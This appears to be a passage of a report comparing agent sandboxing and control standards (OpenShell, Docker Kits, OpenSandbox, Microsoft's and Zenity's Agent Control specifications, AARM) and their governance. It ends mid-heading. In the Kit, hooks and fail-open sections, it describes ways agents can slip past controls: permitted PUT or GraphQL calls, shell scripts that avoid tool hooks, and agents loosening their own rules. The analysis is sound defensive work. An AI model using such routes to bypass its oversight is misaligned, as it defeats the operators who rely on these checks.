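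Some parts of the platform are more open than others. OpenShell is licensed under Apache 2.0, and by late November anyone could install it. Sentry's gateway builds on Envoy, an open source proxy, but NVIDIA lists Sentry among its networking software products and builds it on DOCA, its own software for BlueField hardware. BlueField-4 and Vera are chips that customers must buy or rent.

The two layers also seem to have been at different stages. In October NVIDIA invited developers to start building with OpenShell's code, while its article on Sentry suggested experimenting with DOCA's libraries. That autumn, an organisation could therefore test the software layer more easily than the full design, and judgements of how well the hardware layer works rest mostly on NVIDIA's own account.

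### Who decides what goes into OpenShell

The Apache licence lets anybody copy OpenShell. Control over copying is the only power over the standard that NVIDIA has clearly given up. The company owns the GitHub account that holds the main repository, so it decides who can merge changes and can give outsiders that permission or take it away. It also publishes the releases, the reference for the policy format and the default settings.

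When Ecosyste.ms recorded the project's files in March, they included instructions for contributors and a file that assigns reviewers to parts of the code, but no governance document, list of maintainers or roadmap. Contributors had to certify that they had the right to submit their work, but didn't have to sign a separate agreement with NVIDIA. Outsiders could therefore offer code on fairly easy terms, but had no written rule to cite if NVIDIA turned it down. The project did begin to plan work in public, as the prover's roadmap shows, which lets outsiders see and comment on priorities but not vote on them.

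OpenShell relies on technology from several large companies. Podman came from Red Hat, the default environment for agents is Canonical's Ubuntu, and Z3 came from Microsoft. Supplying a component does not by itself give a company a say over OpenShell's policy format.

Partnership announcements can blur this distinction. SAP, Red Hat, Canonical or Microsoft would count as a maintainer of OpenShell only if its employees reviewed other people's changes, kept part of the code working and had permission to merge. A company that packages OpenShell for its own customers does useful work, but that work requires none of these things. A company that only lends its name to a launch adds publicity and perhaps customers. The reviewer file and the history of merged changes are better evidence of a partner's role than a list of partner logos.

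A partner that maintains code may still have little influence over policy. In NVIDIA's May design, adapters translate OpenShell's instructions into the terms of another company's product, but the gateway and supervisor determine what a file or network rule means. Red Hat, for example, could maintain an excellent adapter for its own systems and still have to ask NVIDIA for a new policy field.

### Sandboxes built in by agent makers

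The companies that make coding agents have their own permission formats. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code read a settings file that listed actions to allow, deny or ask about. A rule could name a tool and a command or file, so the agent could run a project's tests without asking but never read its password file. A separate sandbox used operating system features to restrict what commands could do.

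OpenAI's Codex offered broader choices. The user picked a sandbox mode that limited the agent to reading, let it write within the project or left it unrestricted. The user separately chose when Codex had to ask permission. Codex relied on the operating system to enforce the limits.

The three formats express permissions in different terms. A Claude Code rule can refer to a tool the agent is about to use, a Codex mode sets a general level of freedom, and an OpenShell rule refers to a program and the destination it connects to. Translating between them would lose information. The agent maker knows what its agent's tools are supposed to do, while NVIDIA can apply one policy to agents from rival companies. *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* (Ashley, 2026) reports that both Claude Code and Codex run unmodified inside OpenShell, so a customer can use both kinds of control. The customer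 then has to keep two policies consistent.

### Does the field change too fast for committees?

The case for letting NVIDIA lead rests on three premises. The first is that a committee would be too slow. The internet standards Simcoe studied and the container industry's first specifications each took about two years, while OpenShell changed its basic design within months.

In April, NVIDIA documented a special address for requests to AI models. The proxy added credentials to these requests and forwarded them before consulting the policy. By November, requests to a model provider went through the same checks on program and destination as other traffic. If a committee had approved the April design, it would have written into the standard an exception that NVIDIA soon found it could do without.

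But most of these changes were to the runtime, and a standard doesn't have to specify how a runtime works internally. The policy format changed less. The April reference already had separate sections for files, processes and network access, and paired programs with destinations. All of this was still there in November. A committee could have agreed on those parts while NVIDIA kept moving the supervisor.

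NVIDIA's defenders could reply that the difficult part of the format did change. In April, OpenShell could inspect only ordinary web requests. By November it also had rules for GraphQL and for WebSocket, which keeps a two-way connection open. Each addition required deciding what a rule should match, which is easier to do well after trying the options on real agents. One team can gather that experience quickly.

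This reply is persuasive for new fields but less so as they settle. NVIDIA's own comparison with the early web supports this. Netscape, a browser company, designed the first widely used protocol for encrypted web connections in the 1990s. The IETF took over the work and published its successor, TLS, in 1999. Netscape's speed was valuable at the start, and the protocol remained useful after the IETF took over.

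### Is one team easier to hold responsible?

The second premise is that a single company is easier to hold responsible. When OpenShell has a security flaw, customers know that NVIDIA has to fix it, and NVIDIA can change the format and the runtime in the same release. If a committee wrote the format, the committee and the companies that implemented it might blame each other for a flaw.

NVIDIA's legal terms seem to weaken the premise. In its June documentation, near the start of the developer guide, NVIDIA offers the software "AS IS" and disclaims liability for losses from its use. The Open Agent Safety Platform also includes a principle of shared responsibility, which divides safety work between AI labs, customers and hardware providers. A customer that lost data through a faulty default might not be owed compensation by anyone, even if everyone agreed that NVIDIA should fix the default.

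However, disclaimers like this are normal for open source software, and moving OpenShell to a foundation would not remove them. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to respond to flaws, since it wants customers to trust the hardware it sells alongside OpenShell. This is a weaker form of responsibility than legal liability, but it still has some value.

More seriously, a company can be responsible for a product without controlling the standard. Docker is responsible for flaws in its software even though the OCI governs the image format. NVIDIA could likewise take responsibility for every OpenShell release while sharing control of the policy format with others. The exception is a flaw in the format itself, such as a rule that two products interpret differently. Somebody would then need the authority to correct it urgently, and a committee with a long comment period would be badly suited to that.

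### Must one company design the hardware and software together?

NVIDIA's best technical argument for leading is that a company that makes both the runtime and the hardware can change them together, while two companies would first have to negotiate an interface. To judge a request by the state of the agent's memory, Sentry needs the identity of the agent's container, a description of what its memory should look like, and the policy that applies. The runtime and the hardware have to exchange this information reliably and quickly.

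The design also improves speed. According to NVIDIA, CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, measured sandboxes starting more than three times as fast on Vera as on a leading x86 processor, the type most servers use. Agents completed their work loops 1.8 times as fast. These results are a reason to buy the hardware for large numbers of agents, but they are irrelevant to who should decide how a policy file expresses permission to open a pull request.

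OpenShell itself is the main evidence against the premise, because it runs without a BlueField-4 or a Vera. It works with several container systems and virtual machines, and it enforces its file rules with Landlock, which NVIDIA doesn't control. Both OpenShell and Sentry evaluate rules with Open Policy Agent, a general policy engine that the CNCF hosts, as it does Envoy. NVIDIA therefore built its integrated design partly from components under neutral governance.

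NVIDIA could answer that those components are mature and general, whereas nobody yet knows the right interface between a runtime and a chip that inspects its memory. That seems correct, and it is a good reason for NVIDIA to lead on that interface for some time, but not for it to control the permission format. If one company controls both, it may also be tempted to add permissions that only its own hardware can enforce, making it harder for customers who adopt them to leave.

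### An open standard or a product launch

Ashley, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, asked in March whether NVIDIA would treat OpenShell as the basis of an open standard or as a product launch. He was enthusiastic about the design. He thinks customers should demand that every agent runtime put its controls outside the agent, whether or not they choose NVIDIA's. His firm advises technology companies, including some of those he discusses.

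Ashley also saw what NVIDIA stood to gain. If businesses adopt OpenShell as their normal environment for agents, NVIDIA controls the boundary around agents that run on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The open licence makes adoption easier because a cloud provider can use the software without negotiating a contract.

He compared OpenShell with Linux, Kubernetes and OpenTelemetry (a common system for collecting data about running software), and argued that open licences helped all three become standards. The comparison gives only limited support to company control. No single company ever controlled Linux, Google gave Kubernetes to a foundation in 2015, when version 1.0 came out, and OpenTelemetry began in the same foundation. Besides the open licences, competitors had reason to believe that no rival could set the direction of these projects alone.

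Ashley's own tests were mostly practical: outside security audits, examples of use in regulated industries and better tools for monitoring agents. He warned that if OpenShell remained a preview for developers, somebody else could copy the code and turn the copy into the standard. By November NVIDIA had introduced a regular release schedule and more places for other companies' software to connect. Those steps make OpenShell more dependable, but to make it an open standard, NVIDIA would also have to let others decide what the policy format contains.

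Competitors may not wait for that. Ashley gave the cloud providers about a year to respond, and by the end of October he and a colleague were already analysing Google's Agent Compute Engine, whose sandbox also keeps credentials out of the agent's reach. Companies can enforce rules from outside the agent without adopting NVIDIA's file format, so the practice may become common while the formats remain incompatible.

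## Docker's Kit format, Alibaba's OpenSandbox and the case for foundations

On 10 November 2026 NVIDIA contributed OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). Barkley (2026) writes in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that the organisations that build OpenShell into their products will govern it. His announcement links to a GitHub account under the project's name, not NVIDIA's, but he doesn't explain who can approve changes there.

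NVIDIA had a better technical case than most companies for keeping control, but it still gave the project away less than nine months after the code appeared. Docker has promised its Kit format to the same foundation, and in October Alibaba gave its OpenSandbox software to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). All three companies evidently expect to gain more from sharing than from sole ownership. But they are sharing different things, and a donation alone does not determine who decides what a permission policy can express.

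### How a Kit asks for access

An OCI image contains a program and the settings for starting it, but has no field for what the program is allowed to access. A company can pin an image by its digest, a fingerprint calculated from the contents, and still run it with different access on two machines. Gilbert (2026), the AAIF's executive director, calls this "the agentic container gap".

Docker's earlier Kit formats listed the agent's permissions in a separate file. Version 3 of the specification, from September 2026, puts them inside the image. The image's layers hold the files, as usual, and an annotation (a labelled text field in the image's manifest) holds the agent's requests for access. Existing registries can store a Kit and existing tools can sign it. Changing a request changes the image's digest, so a signature covers both the agent and its requests.

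A sandbox starts from exactly one workload Kit, which supplies the agent's file system. Developers can add mixins, smaller Kits that each contribute something like a command-line tool and the access it needs. They can also publish a combination as a set (Bisi, 2026, *Docker Sandbox Kits*). If two Kits in a combination provide the same component, the runtime reports an error instead of letting one silently replace the other.

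Each request has a type and a version number. In Docker's *Build a tool mixin*, a Kit for Claude Code makes separate requests for a connection to Anthropic's API and for the API key that the developer has stored on the host. A Kit that requested only the key couldn't connect to the API to use it. The proxy keeps the real key outside the sandbox, as in the pull request example.

A Kit cannot grant itself anything. The host decides on each request in roughly this order:

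1. The runtime reads the annotation and lists the requests.
2. The developer approves or refuses the use of a stored credential.
3. The runtime combines the Kit's network rules with the developer's own. If the developer's employer has set an organisation policy, that policy takes precedence, and Docker gives individual users no way to override it.
4. If the host can't meet a required request, the sandbox doesn't start. The Kit's author can mark a request as optional, which lets the agent start without it.

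Docker's Kit for GitHub's command-line program shows how the network rules work. It requests permission to use six HTTP methods with GitHub's API, including POST, PUT and DELETE, but has a deny rule for DELETE requests to any path under `/repos/`. The deny rule takes precedence, so an agent can open a pull request but can't delete the repository.

Bisi found this example convincing because a reviewer can read it at a glance, but a reviewer would still need to know GitHub's API well. The deny rule blocks the obvious way to destroy a repository, but an agent could still damage one in several ways. For example, it could merge a pull request with a PUT request, which the Kit allows, or delete a branch through GraphQL, which uses POST for everything.

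### Two updates to the same Kit

Software changes often, and people who have to approve every update may stop reading what they approve. The Kit specification therefore condenses a Kit's requests into a single list. When an update arrives, a runtime can compare the new list with the last approved one.

Let A be the set of actions that a Kit's allow rules cover, and D the set that its deny rules cover. The Kit asks for everything in A that is not in D. An update needs no fresh approval if

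$$A_{\text{new}} \setminus D_{\text{new}} \subseteq A_{\text{old}} \setminus D_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose a developer has approved the GitHub Kit, and its author releases an update with a newer copy of the command-line program. The author has also decided that agents shouldn't merge their own work, so the update drops the permission to send PUT requests. The runtime can install the update without further approval because the developer has already approved every request the new version can send.

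Now suppose the author instead leaves the allow rules alone and removes the deny rule. A DELETE request to `/repos/acme/shop`, which would delete that repository, is no longer in D. The new version would permit more than the old one, so the runtime must stop for approval. A hurried reviewer might mistake the change for tidying up, because the file gets shorter and mentions no new website.

The Kit check resembles the one NVIDIA's prover makes, but it compares a policy with the last approved version instead of the maximum an organisation allows. So a series of updates can't slowly widen an agent's access unless somebody approves each step.

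The check covers only what a program is allowed to access, so if an attacker had tampered with the new command-line program in the first update, the runtime would still have installed it automatically, with permission to write to the company's repositories. A signature would help only if the attacker couldn't sign the new version. A cautious company might still reasonably want a person to approve every update to a tool with broad access.

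### Docker's tests and its promise to the CNCF

Docker publishes two conformance suites with the specification. One checks Kits and can reject badly formed ones. The other tests whether a runtime handles each type of request as the specification requires, for example by blocking a website that isn't on the allowed list.

The runtime tests matter more for safety because, as Bisi points out, the annotation has no effect without a conforming runtime. A Kit is an ordinary image, so a developer could start it with standard container software, which would ignore both the requests and the deny rules. Kubernetes has the same problem when it accepts a network policy that no plugin enforces.

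A rival can run both test suites without Docker's permission. But Docker wrote the specification and the tests, and its own runtime was the first to conform. AWS, Datadog, Snyk and others worked with Docker on Kits for their own tools, which makes the format more useful to customers. A runtime from a second company would be better evidence that the specification works independently of Docker's product. Philips wanted two independent implementations before the OCI image format reached version 1.0, and in October Bisi named only one runtime for Kits.

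Docker's name is also built into the format. The request types in its examples begin with `com.docker.sandbox`, so a competitor's customers would write Docker's name into their policies. A foundation could rename the types, but existing Kits would then need updating or runtimes would have to recognise both names. An earlier change to the format has already caused some incompatibility. Docker still supports version 2 Kits, but its built-in agents now use version 3 and can't accept version 2 mixins.

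Dupuis, who wrote the Kit specification, argues that a permission format loses value when the company selling the runtime also owns the format. Docker announced its commitment to the CNCF on 24 September and still described it as a commitment a week later (Docker, 2026). In mid-October, Bisi found that the specification was not yet a CNCF project and that the governance file still named Docker as the maintainer. On 10 November, CNCF (2026) highlighted OpenShell and Google's Agent Substrate among its new projects. The foundation does not appear to have announced the Kit specification's acceptance by early December.

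The CNCF can accept projects quickly. Google applied to donate gVisor, its sandboxing software, on 7 September, and the CNCF accepted it three weeks later. Docker may have good reasons to take longer, such as waiting for the format to settle, but in the meantime it gets credit for a neutral standard while keeping full control of the text.

### What OpenSandbox standardises

Alibaba's OpenSandbox covers a different layer, the calls developers use to start and run sandboxes. In AAIF's *Agentic AI Foundation Announces Four New Projects* (2026), Xiaobin Xu of Alibaba says of OpenSandbox that "we don't want its future to be defined by a single company".

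OpenSandbox has two main interfaces. An application uses the lifecycle interface to create, pause and delete a sandbox. It uses the execution interface to run commands and move files inside the sandbox, and to read output as the agent produces it. OpenSandbox can start sandboxes through Docker on one machine or through Kubernetes on many, so a team could test a coding agent on a laptop and move it to a data centre without rewriting the application's calls to these interfaces. Other companies can also connect their own runtimes.

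Two companies could use the common calls to send the same request for a sandbox and get very different levels of protection. The Docker option refers to Docker's ordinary container software, which provides weaker isolation than the microVM product that runs Kits.

OpenSandbox standardises little permission policy. It has a separate interface for rules about outgoing network traffic, and a component running beside the sandbox applies them. An application can read or change those rules while the agent is working. Operators can require callers to authenticate; otherwise they need another way to stop an agent from loosening its own restrictions.

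Rules about outgoing traffic are useful, but they cover much less than a security team would put in a full policy. Rules about which folders an agent can change or which tools it can call belong elsewhere.

### How the Agentic AI Foundation works

The Linux Foundation launched the AAIF in December 2025 with three projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Block contributed an agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. By October 2026 the AAIF hosted ten projects.

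Companies join at the Platinum, Gold or Silver level and pay accordingly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were among the first Platinum members, and Docker is a Gold member. In the Linux Foundation's usual arrangement, each top-level member appoints one representative to the governing board, while lower-level members share a few elected representatives. The board handles money and strategy, and a technical committee assesses projects.

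The CNCF, also part of the Linux Foundation, similarly makes its governing board responsible for marketing, business and budgets, and its Technical Oversight Committee responsible for the technical vision (CNCF, 2026). Large members therefore have more influence over a foundation's spending than over the text of any one specification.

The AAIF and the CNCF both call their entry level "Sandbox", which has nothing to do with isolating agents. The AAIF added its Sandbox phase in 2026. Surtani (2026), the foundation's co-founder and chief technology officer, explains in *Catch Them Early* that its original rules kept out promising projects by requiring widespread production use. The AAIF had copied its entry standard from the CNCF, which started with Kubernetes when cloud computing was nearly ten years old, whereas he estimates that agentic AI is about two years old.

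| Phase | What a project needs |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | A working implementation, a named and active maintainer, and either early outside interest or a credible case that the project should exist |
| Growth | Production use by two unaffiliated organisations, code from at least two organisations over six months, and a growth plan that a sponsor on the technical committee accepts |
| Impact | Use on a wide scale |

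Sandbox projects get standard infrastructure but no funding or marketing. The foundation reviews them after six months, and if a project hasn't applied for Growth within twelve, the technical committee discusses archiving it. Surtani wants people to judge the scheme partly by how many projects leave, and he thinks the foundation will have been too cautious if it has archived none after two years.

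None of the entry tests requires a company to give up control. A project could reach Growth with nearly all its code from one company and a few changes from another. Surtani's examples of suitable Sandbox projects include a framework whose founding company still writes most of the code. He says such projects receive "a home and a neutral flag". Customers could easily assume from the flag that competitors already share the decisions.

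### Who decides what goes into the Model Context Protocol

Donating a protocol to a foundation does not always change who controls its technical direction. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the AAIF thirteen months later. The foundation became its owner, but the existing maintainers kept making the technical decisions.

Suppose a security team wants every tool call to identify the person the agent is acting for. Under the protocol's rules at the time of the donation, the team would write a proposal and find a maintainer to sponsor it. The core maintainers, who included employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, would then discuss it and decide. The lead maintainers could veto that decision, and they also chose the core maintainers. The AAIF's governing board would have no vote on the proposal, however much its members paid.

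These rules protect the protocol from a company that wants to buy influence, but they also leave a great deal of power with its creators. In October 2026 the AAIF still listed David Soria Parra, an Anthropic employee, as lead maintainer. If everyone with a veto works for Anthropic, the protocol's governance is not strictly neutral, although Anthropic can no longer take the protocol back and would have to block a popular change in public.

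Google has promised a more thorough change for gVisor. *gVisor is being donated to CNCF* (Perot and Chen, 2026) sets out a plan with dates. The project would first add maintainers from outside Google who can merge changes, and Google's internal tests would no longer hold up contributions. A few months later, gVisor would adopt voting by organisation so that Google could not decide alone.

The plan also shows that a project can join the CNCF well before its governance becomes neutral. *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026) reports that the foundation had accepted gVisor by early November, before the date for voting by organisation. OpenShell's position is less clear, because Barkley promises that a group of organisations will govern it but gives no voting rule or date.

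### Whether rivals avoid what a rival owns

The main argument for foundations is that companies are reluctant to depend on something a competitor controls. gVisor is a good test of this argument because Google released it under an open licence in 2018 but kept control of it for eight years.

gVisor sits between a program and the host's kernel. It handles the program's requests with its own version of Linux, so a hostile program has fewer chances to attack the real kernel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Ant Group all use it, which means Google's ownership did not keep other companies away. But Perot and Chen, who work on gVisor at Google, describe two ways in which ownership held it back.

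Google offered the Linux kernel's maintainers changes that made gVisor considerably faster. Perot and Chen report that the maintainers rejected the changes because Google wholly owned gVisor. Google and a few other companies could apply the changes to their own machines, but everybody else got the slower version and often a poor first impression of gVisor.

The other was about cloud providers. Google, DigitalOcean and Modal sell general computing services based on gVisor, but Google's largest competitors do not, even though their customers install it themselves. Perot and Chen conclude that these companies were probably wary of Google's control. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from other causes. Amazon has its own sandboxing technology, and Perot and Chen also mention gVisor's reputation for slowness and auditors who trust only virtual machines. Perot and Chen were also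 arguing for a donation they had pushed for inside Google.

But a standard can be widely adopted before a foundation controls it. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted MCP in 2025 while it still belonged to Anthropic, and Docker's image format had spread across the industry before the Open Container Initiative existed.

The difference may lie in how much a rival has to rely on the owner. OpenAI could implement MCP from the published text and stop whenever it liked, but a cloud provider selling gVisor would have built a product on code that Google could change or neglect. If so, neutral ownership matters more for a runtime than for a simple format. A permission format falls in between, because a rival can copy its text but needs new fields whenever its enforcement point gains a capability.

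The gVisor donation should provide better evidence fairly soon. If Linux's maintainers accept the changes they previously refused, and a large competitor starts selling gVisor, Perot and Chen will look right about the cause.

### Whether a foundation outlasts a company's plans

A company can lose interest in a project, or keep it alive only for its own purposes. Perot and Chen say gVisor could let people run Linux programs on a Mac or isolate untrusted programs on a home computer, but this work has little commercial value to Google and is hard to justify while Google sets the priorities.

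A foundation can prevent a former owner from taking back a project's name, but it can't make anyone work on the project, as the fate of rkt showed. The AAIF openly acknowledges this problem with its twelve-month limit for Sandbox projects. A security team that adopts one of these projects has no assurance that anybody will be fixing it two years later.

Commitments from other employers are better evidence that a project will last. Ant Group, Modal and Tines have agreed to supply long-term maintainers for gVisor, so it has some chance of surviving if Google stops supporting it. Barkley reports hundreds of organisations using OpenShell and tens of thousands of contributions, but he doesn't separate NVIDIA's contributions from those of outsiders. OpenShell could have many users and still stall if NVIDIA moved its engineers elsewhere.

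Specifications need less maintenance than software. If Docker gave away the Kit specification and then stopped working on it, other companies could still read the text and build to it, but a runtime becomes dangerous quite quickly if nobody patches it. The claim that shared ownership outlasts one company's strategy is therefore stronger for a permission format than for the program that enforces it.

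### Whether it is cheaper to share control early

Surtani argues that neutral governance is easier to set up while a project is young than later. Once a company has built products and hired staff around its control of a project, it has more to lose by giving up that control. Neutral governance also helps a young project with a single maintainer, because engineers from other companies may be more willing to join.

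Surtani's main example is OpenTracing and OpenCensus, two competing projects that helped developers follow a request through a large system. They merged into OpenTelemetry in 2019. He says the merger was difficult because of governance, not technology.

The history doesn't fit his argument very well. OpenTracing came under the CNCF's neutral governance in 2016, when it was still new, but Google released a rival, OpenCensus, in 2018. The episode is better evidence that foundations can help rival projects merge, though with some drawbacks, than that joining a foundation early avoids the need to merge.

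gVisor suggests that late reform is manageable. Google has to move the project's testing systems, bring in new maintainers and write voting rules, which Perot and Chen expect to take months. If they are right about the kernel changes and the cloud providers, the larger cost was eight years of slower adoption. That supports Surtani's conclusion, though for a different reason from the one he gives.

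Joining a foundation does not freeze a format's design. The AAIF asks a Sandbox project for a maintainer and working code, not a finished specification, so a company can share control of a format while it is still changing. Early governance would be harmful if it froze a design before people understood the problem, and that risk is greater once a foundation or its members begin to promise that the format will stay the same.

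### Rival formats under neutral ownership

In *Docker Commits to Bringing the Sandbox Kit Spec to the CNCF*, Docker argued that without a common format, every runtime supplier could ship its own, and that the OCI was created to prevent this kind of fragmentation. Seven weeks later, the CNCF accepted OpenShell, which has its own policy format.

| | Docker's Kit format | OpenShell's policy format | OpenSandbox |
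|---|---|---|---|
| Owner in early December 2026 | Docker, with a promise to the CNCF | CNCF | AAIF |
| Main purpose | To list the access an agent asks for | To set the access an operator allows | To start and run sandboxes |
| Where the rules are | Inside the agent's image | In a separate file | In a component beside the running sandbox |
| What the rules cover | Websites, types of request, credentials, volumes and ports | Websites, types of request, programs and folders | Outgoing network traffic |

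The three projects partly overlap. In principle, a company could use OpenSandbox to start an agent from a Kit and let OpenShell enforce the limits. But each project has its own way to specify which websites an agent may contact, the rule almost every customer needs. A security team using all three would have to keep three sets of rules consistent.

Neither foundation is likely to choose between competing formats. The CNCF hosts both containerd and CRI-O, which do much the same job for Kubernetes, and lets users decide between them. This policy keeps the CNCF from backing the wrong design too early and is one reason competitors are willing to contribute. It also means customers can't assume that two permission formats work together just because the CNCF hosts both.

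The projects and foundations cooperate to some extent. NVIDIA and Google are connecting OpenShell to Agent Substrate, which pauses idle agents to free computing power. Gilbert used the AAIF's website to promote Docker's format, even though Docker had promised it to the CNCF. He also praised members for working on a shared format "rather than each shipping its own". But within six weeks the AAIF had taken in OpenSandbox and the CNCF had taken in OpenShell, each with its own network rules.

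Common ownership could make a later merger easier, since both foundations belong to the Linux Foundation and no company would have to hand its property to a competitor. The maintainers could begin with a shared way to write network rules and leave the rest of each format alone. They would have to do this voluntarily, because both foundations leave technical decisions to the projects.

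## Standards for checking agent actions, from companies, coalitions and governments

OpenShell, Docker's Kits and OpenSandbox can each stop an agent from contacting a mail server. But if the agent's job includes sending mail, somebody has to allow that connection, and the remaining risk depends on who receives each message and what it contains. Microsoft gives a similar example with an access token for Slack, the workplace chat service. The token is safe while the agent posts a meeting summary, but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

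Several groups therefore want another check above the sandbox. It runs before each tool call and can allow the call, block it, change it or refer it to a person. Between February and June 2026, a security researcher, a start-up and Microsoft each launched a specification for this check. Governments have also begun work on agent standards, but mostly more general ones.

### How the check handles one email

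In April, Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, open source software that intercepts agents' actions. In June, it released the Agent Control Specification, which defines how such software requests a decision and which responses it can receive. Microsoft has since made the specification the Toolkit's policy layer.

In Microsoft's example, an email agent may write only to people inside the company. The developer names the policy in a short file, the manifest, and sets it to run before each tool call. The policy itself is in Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine that OpenShell also uses. Suppose the agent tries to write to a customer:

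1. The agent framework, the software that connects the model to its tools, pauses before calling the email tool.
2. It gives the decision engine a snapshot with the tool's name, the recipient and anything else the policy may need, such as the user's role and the agent's earlier tool calls.
3. The engine puts this into a standard form and adds the tool's security labels. It can also add evidence from other software, such as a classifier that looks for personal data.
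4. The policy finds that the recipient is outside the company, and the engine returns "deny".
5. The framework drops the call, so the email never leaves.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* has seven other checkpoints: when the agent starts and stops, when input arrives, before and after each call to the model, after each tool call, and before the final output. The engine can respond in five ways: allow an action, allow it with a warning, deny it, escalate it to a person, or transform it, for example by redacting part of a message.

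The engine stores no state between calls. To prevent the Slack leak, the framework has to record that the agent read a confidential document and include that fact in every later snapshot. Otherwise, the engine may approve the message even though the policy is correct.

Microsoft calls the engine deterministic because the same inputs always produce the same decision. But those inputs can include the output of an AI classifier, which may vary from one run to the next. To replay a decision, an investigator would need the classifier's original output as well as the policy and the snapshot.

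### Where the check sits

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* says the toolkit attaches to hooks, the points where a framework lets other code run. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a proposal to the LF AI & Data Foundation, describes this setup as external to the agent and impossible to bypass.

When an agent has a tool that runs shell commands, hooks that check its tool calls can miss some of its actions. A hook can check the command, but the command may start a script that sends an email without calling the email tool. A sandbox's proxy would still detect the connection. Each layer can therefore catch actions that the other misses, and a company that relied on the hooks alone would be trusting the framework to route every action through them.

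A network gateway is harder to bypass, but it can check less of what an agent does. Agentgateway, an open source proxy for agent traffic, can cover four of Microsoft's eight checkpoints, according to the project (agentgateway, 2026). These are the checkpoints before and after calls to models and tools. Microsoft's software has to cover the other four from inside the agent.

Both arrangements depend on which events the agent platform reports. Gen, the security company that owns Norton, built protection for several platforms and found that it could block an action on one but couldn't see the same action on another. No policy format can fix that unless the platforms agree to report the same events. Gen responded by publishing its own standard, the AI Agent Runtime Safety Standard.

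### Two separate projects called Agent Control

The Agent Control Standard and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification are different projects, although both are abbreviated ACS. *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* (Montenegro, 2026), by an analyst at Futurum, traces the Standard to Zenity, a security start-up that launched it at its own event on 27 May. Microsoft released the Specification six days later. The projects differ in their checkpoints and in the answers a check can return, so a policy written for one won't work in the other without changes.

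Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* lists differences from "upstream ACS". The phrase seems to mean Microsoft's own first version of the specification, from before the company merged it into the Toolkit, though readers could easily think that Microsoft had adapted Zenity's work.

Under the Agent Control Standard, the agent's host runs a hook before an action and sends the details to a separate program, the Guardian Agent. Fogel of Pillar Security, a founding contributor, describes the exchange in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (2026). The Guardian receives the tool's name and arguments, the agent's identity and the earlier turns of the conversation. It can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer the action. The Standard also has hooks for reading and writing the agent's memory and for starting a subagent. Microsoft's list has no separate checkpoint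 for these.

The Standard defines more than the check. It also covers logs in OpenTelemetry and OCSF, and a live inventory of the agent's models, tools and memory stores. Microsoft's Specification defines its own structured records, which omit prompts and tool arguments by default to protect private data.

The projects differ on what should happen if the check itself fails. Microsoft's engine denies the action if it hits an error. The Standard's default is to let the action proceed and record that it went ahead without a decision, according to bar-capsule's *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (2026). A customer can choose to block the action instead.

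Both defaults have a sensible purpose. If all of a company's agents stop whenever one server crashes, the company may be tempted to turn the check off. But under the Standard's default, an attacker who could take the Guardian offline would also remove the protection. This difference matters more to a security team than whether the approving answer is "allow" or "permit", but someone translating a policy between the two formats could easily miss it.

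Version 0.1.0 of the Standard also left "defer" unclear. An agent could read it as an instruction to wait for a set time and then apply a default, or to send more information and ask again. Two products could both follow the text and still handle the same deferral in incompatible ways.

### AARM sets requirements instead of a message format

Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) is a specification for systems that intercept an agent's actions before they happen. Errico (2026) defined it in a paper of the same name, and it came before both Agent Control projects. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association for computer security, has since set up a working group to develop it.

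AARM's documentation sets out what such a system must do and leaves the design to the builder. The system receives the proposed action, the agent's earlier actions, the data the agent has used and the organisation's policy. It judges whether the action fits what the user intended. It can allow, deny, modify or defer the action, or require approval. It then produces a tamper-evident receipt that links the action to its context, the decision and the outcome.

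Unlike Microsoft's engine, an AARM system must build up a history of the session. That should make the Slack leak easier to catch, because the policy doesn't depend on the framework to resend every relevant fact. Judging intent is harder. If a user asks an agent to "sort out this complaint", a refund might be what the user wanted or far more than they meant to authorise, and a rule about refunds can't determine which.

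The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) divides AARM into seven components, including a policy engine, an approval service and a receipt generator. AARM doesn't prescribe the messages between products, so two products could have all seven components and still be unable to exchange a request. It could therefore complement either Agent Control project. For example, a product might use Microsoft's format for decisions and add the session history and receipts that AARM requires.

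| | Microsoft's Agent Control Specification | Agent Control Standard | AARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check sits | In hooks inside the agent's application, or partly in a gateway | In a separate Guardian that hooks consult | Wherever a system can stop an action before it happens |
| What it receives | A snapshot from the framework, tool labels and evidence from classifiers | The tool, its arguments, the agent's identity and earlier turns | The action, session history, policy and the user's apparent intent |
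| What it can answer | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform | Permit, deny, modify, ask, defer | Allow, deny, modify, defer, require approval |
| Who develops the text | The Toolkit's maintainers, led by Microsoft | A project within OWASP | A Cloud Security Alliance working group |

### When a person takes an hour to answer

When a person has to approve an agent's action, circumstances can change before the person answers. Automatic checks mostly avoid this problem. Suppose an agent asks to delete an unpaid invoice. A colleague then records a payment, and an hour later a manager approves the deletion, still thinking the invoice is unpaid.

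Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, propose a remedy. Their specification, which the company Accentrust oversees, puts the check in a gateway in front of the application. By default, an agent's request to change something becomes a draft for a person to review. The gateway can also tie the draft to the current state of the record:

$$w = H(C(W(t,x)))$$

Here t is the tool, x is the agent's request, and W returns the relevant facts about the record, such as its version number. C writes those facts in a fixed form, and H turns the result into a short digital fingerprint, w. When the manager approves the deletion, the gateway recalculates w. The payment has changed the invoice's version, so the fingerprints differ and the gateway blocks the deletion.

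This protection is optional, and it works only if W includes the right facts. If a developer left the payment status and version number out of W, the fingerprint would stay the same and the deletion would go ahead.

### Who can change the text

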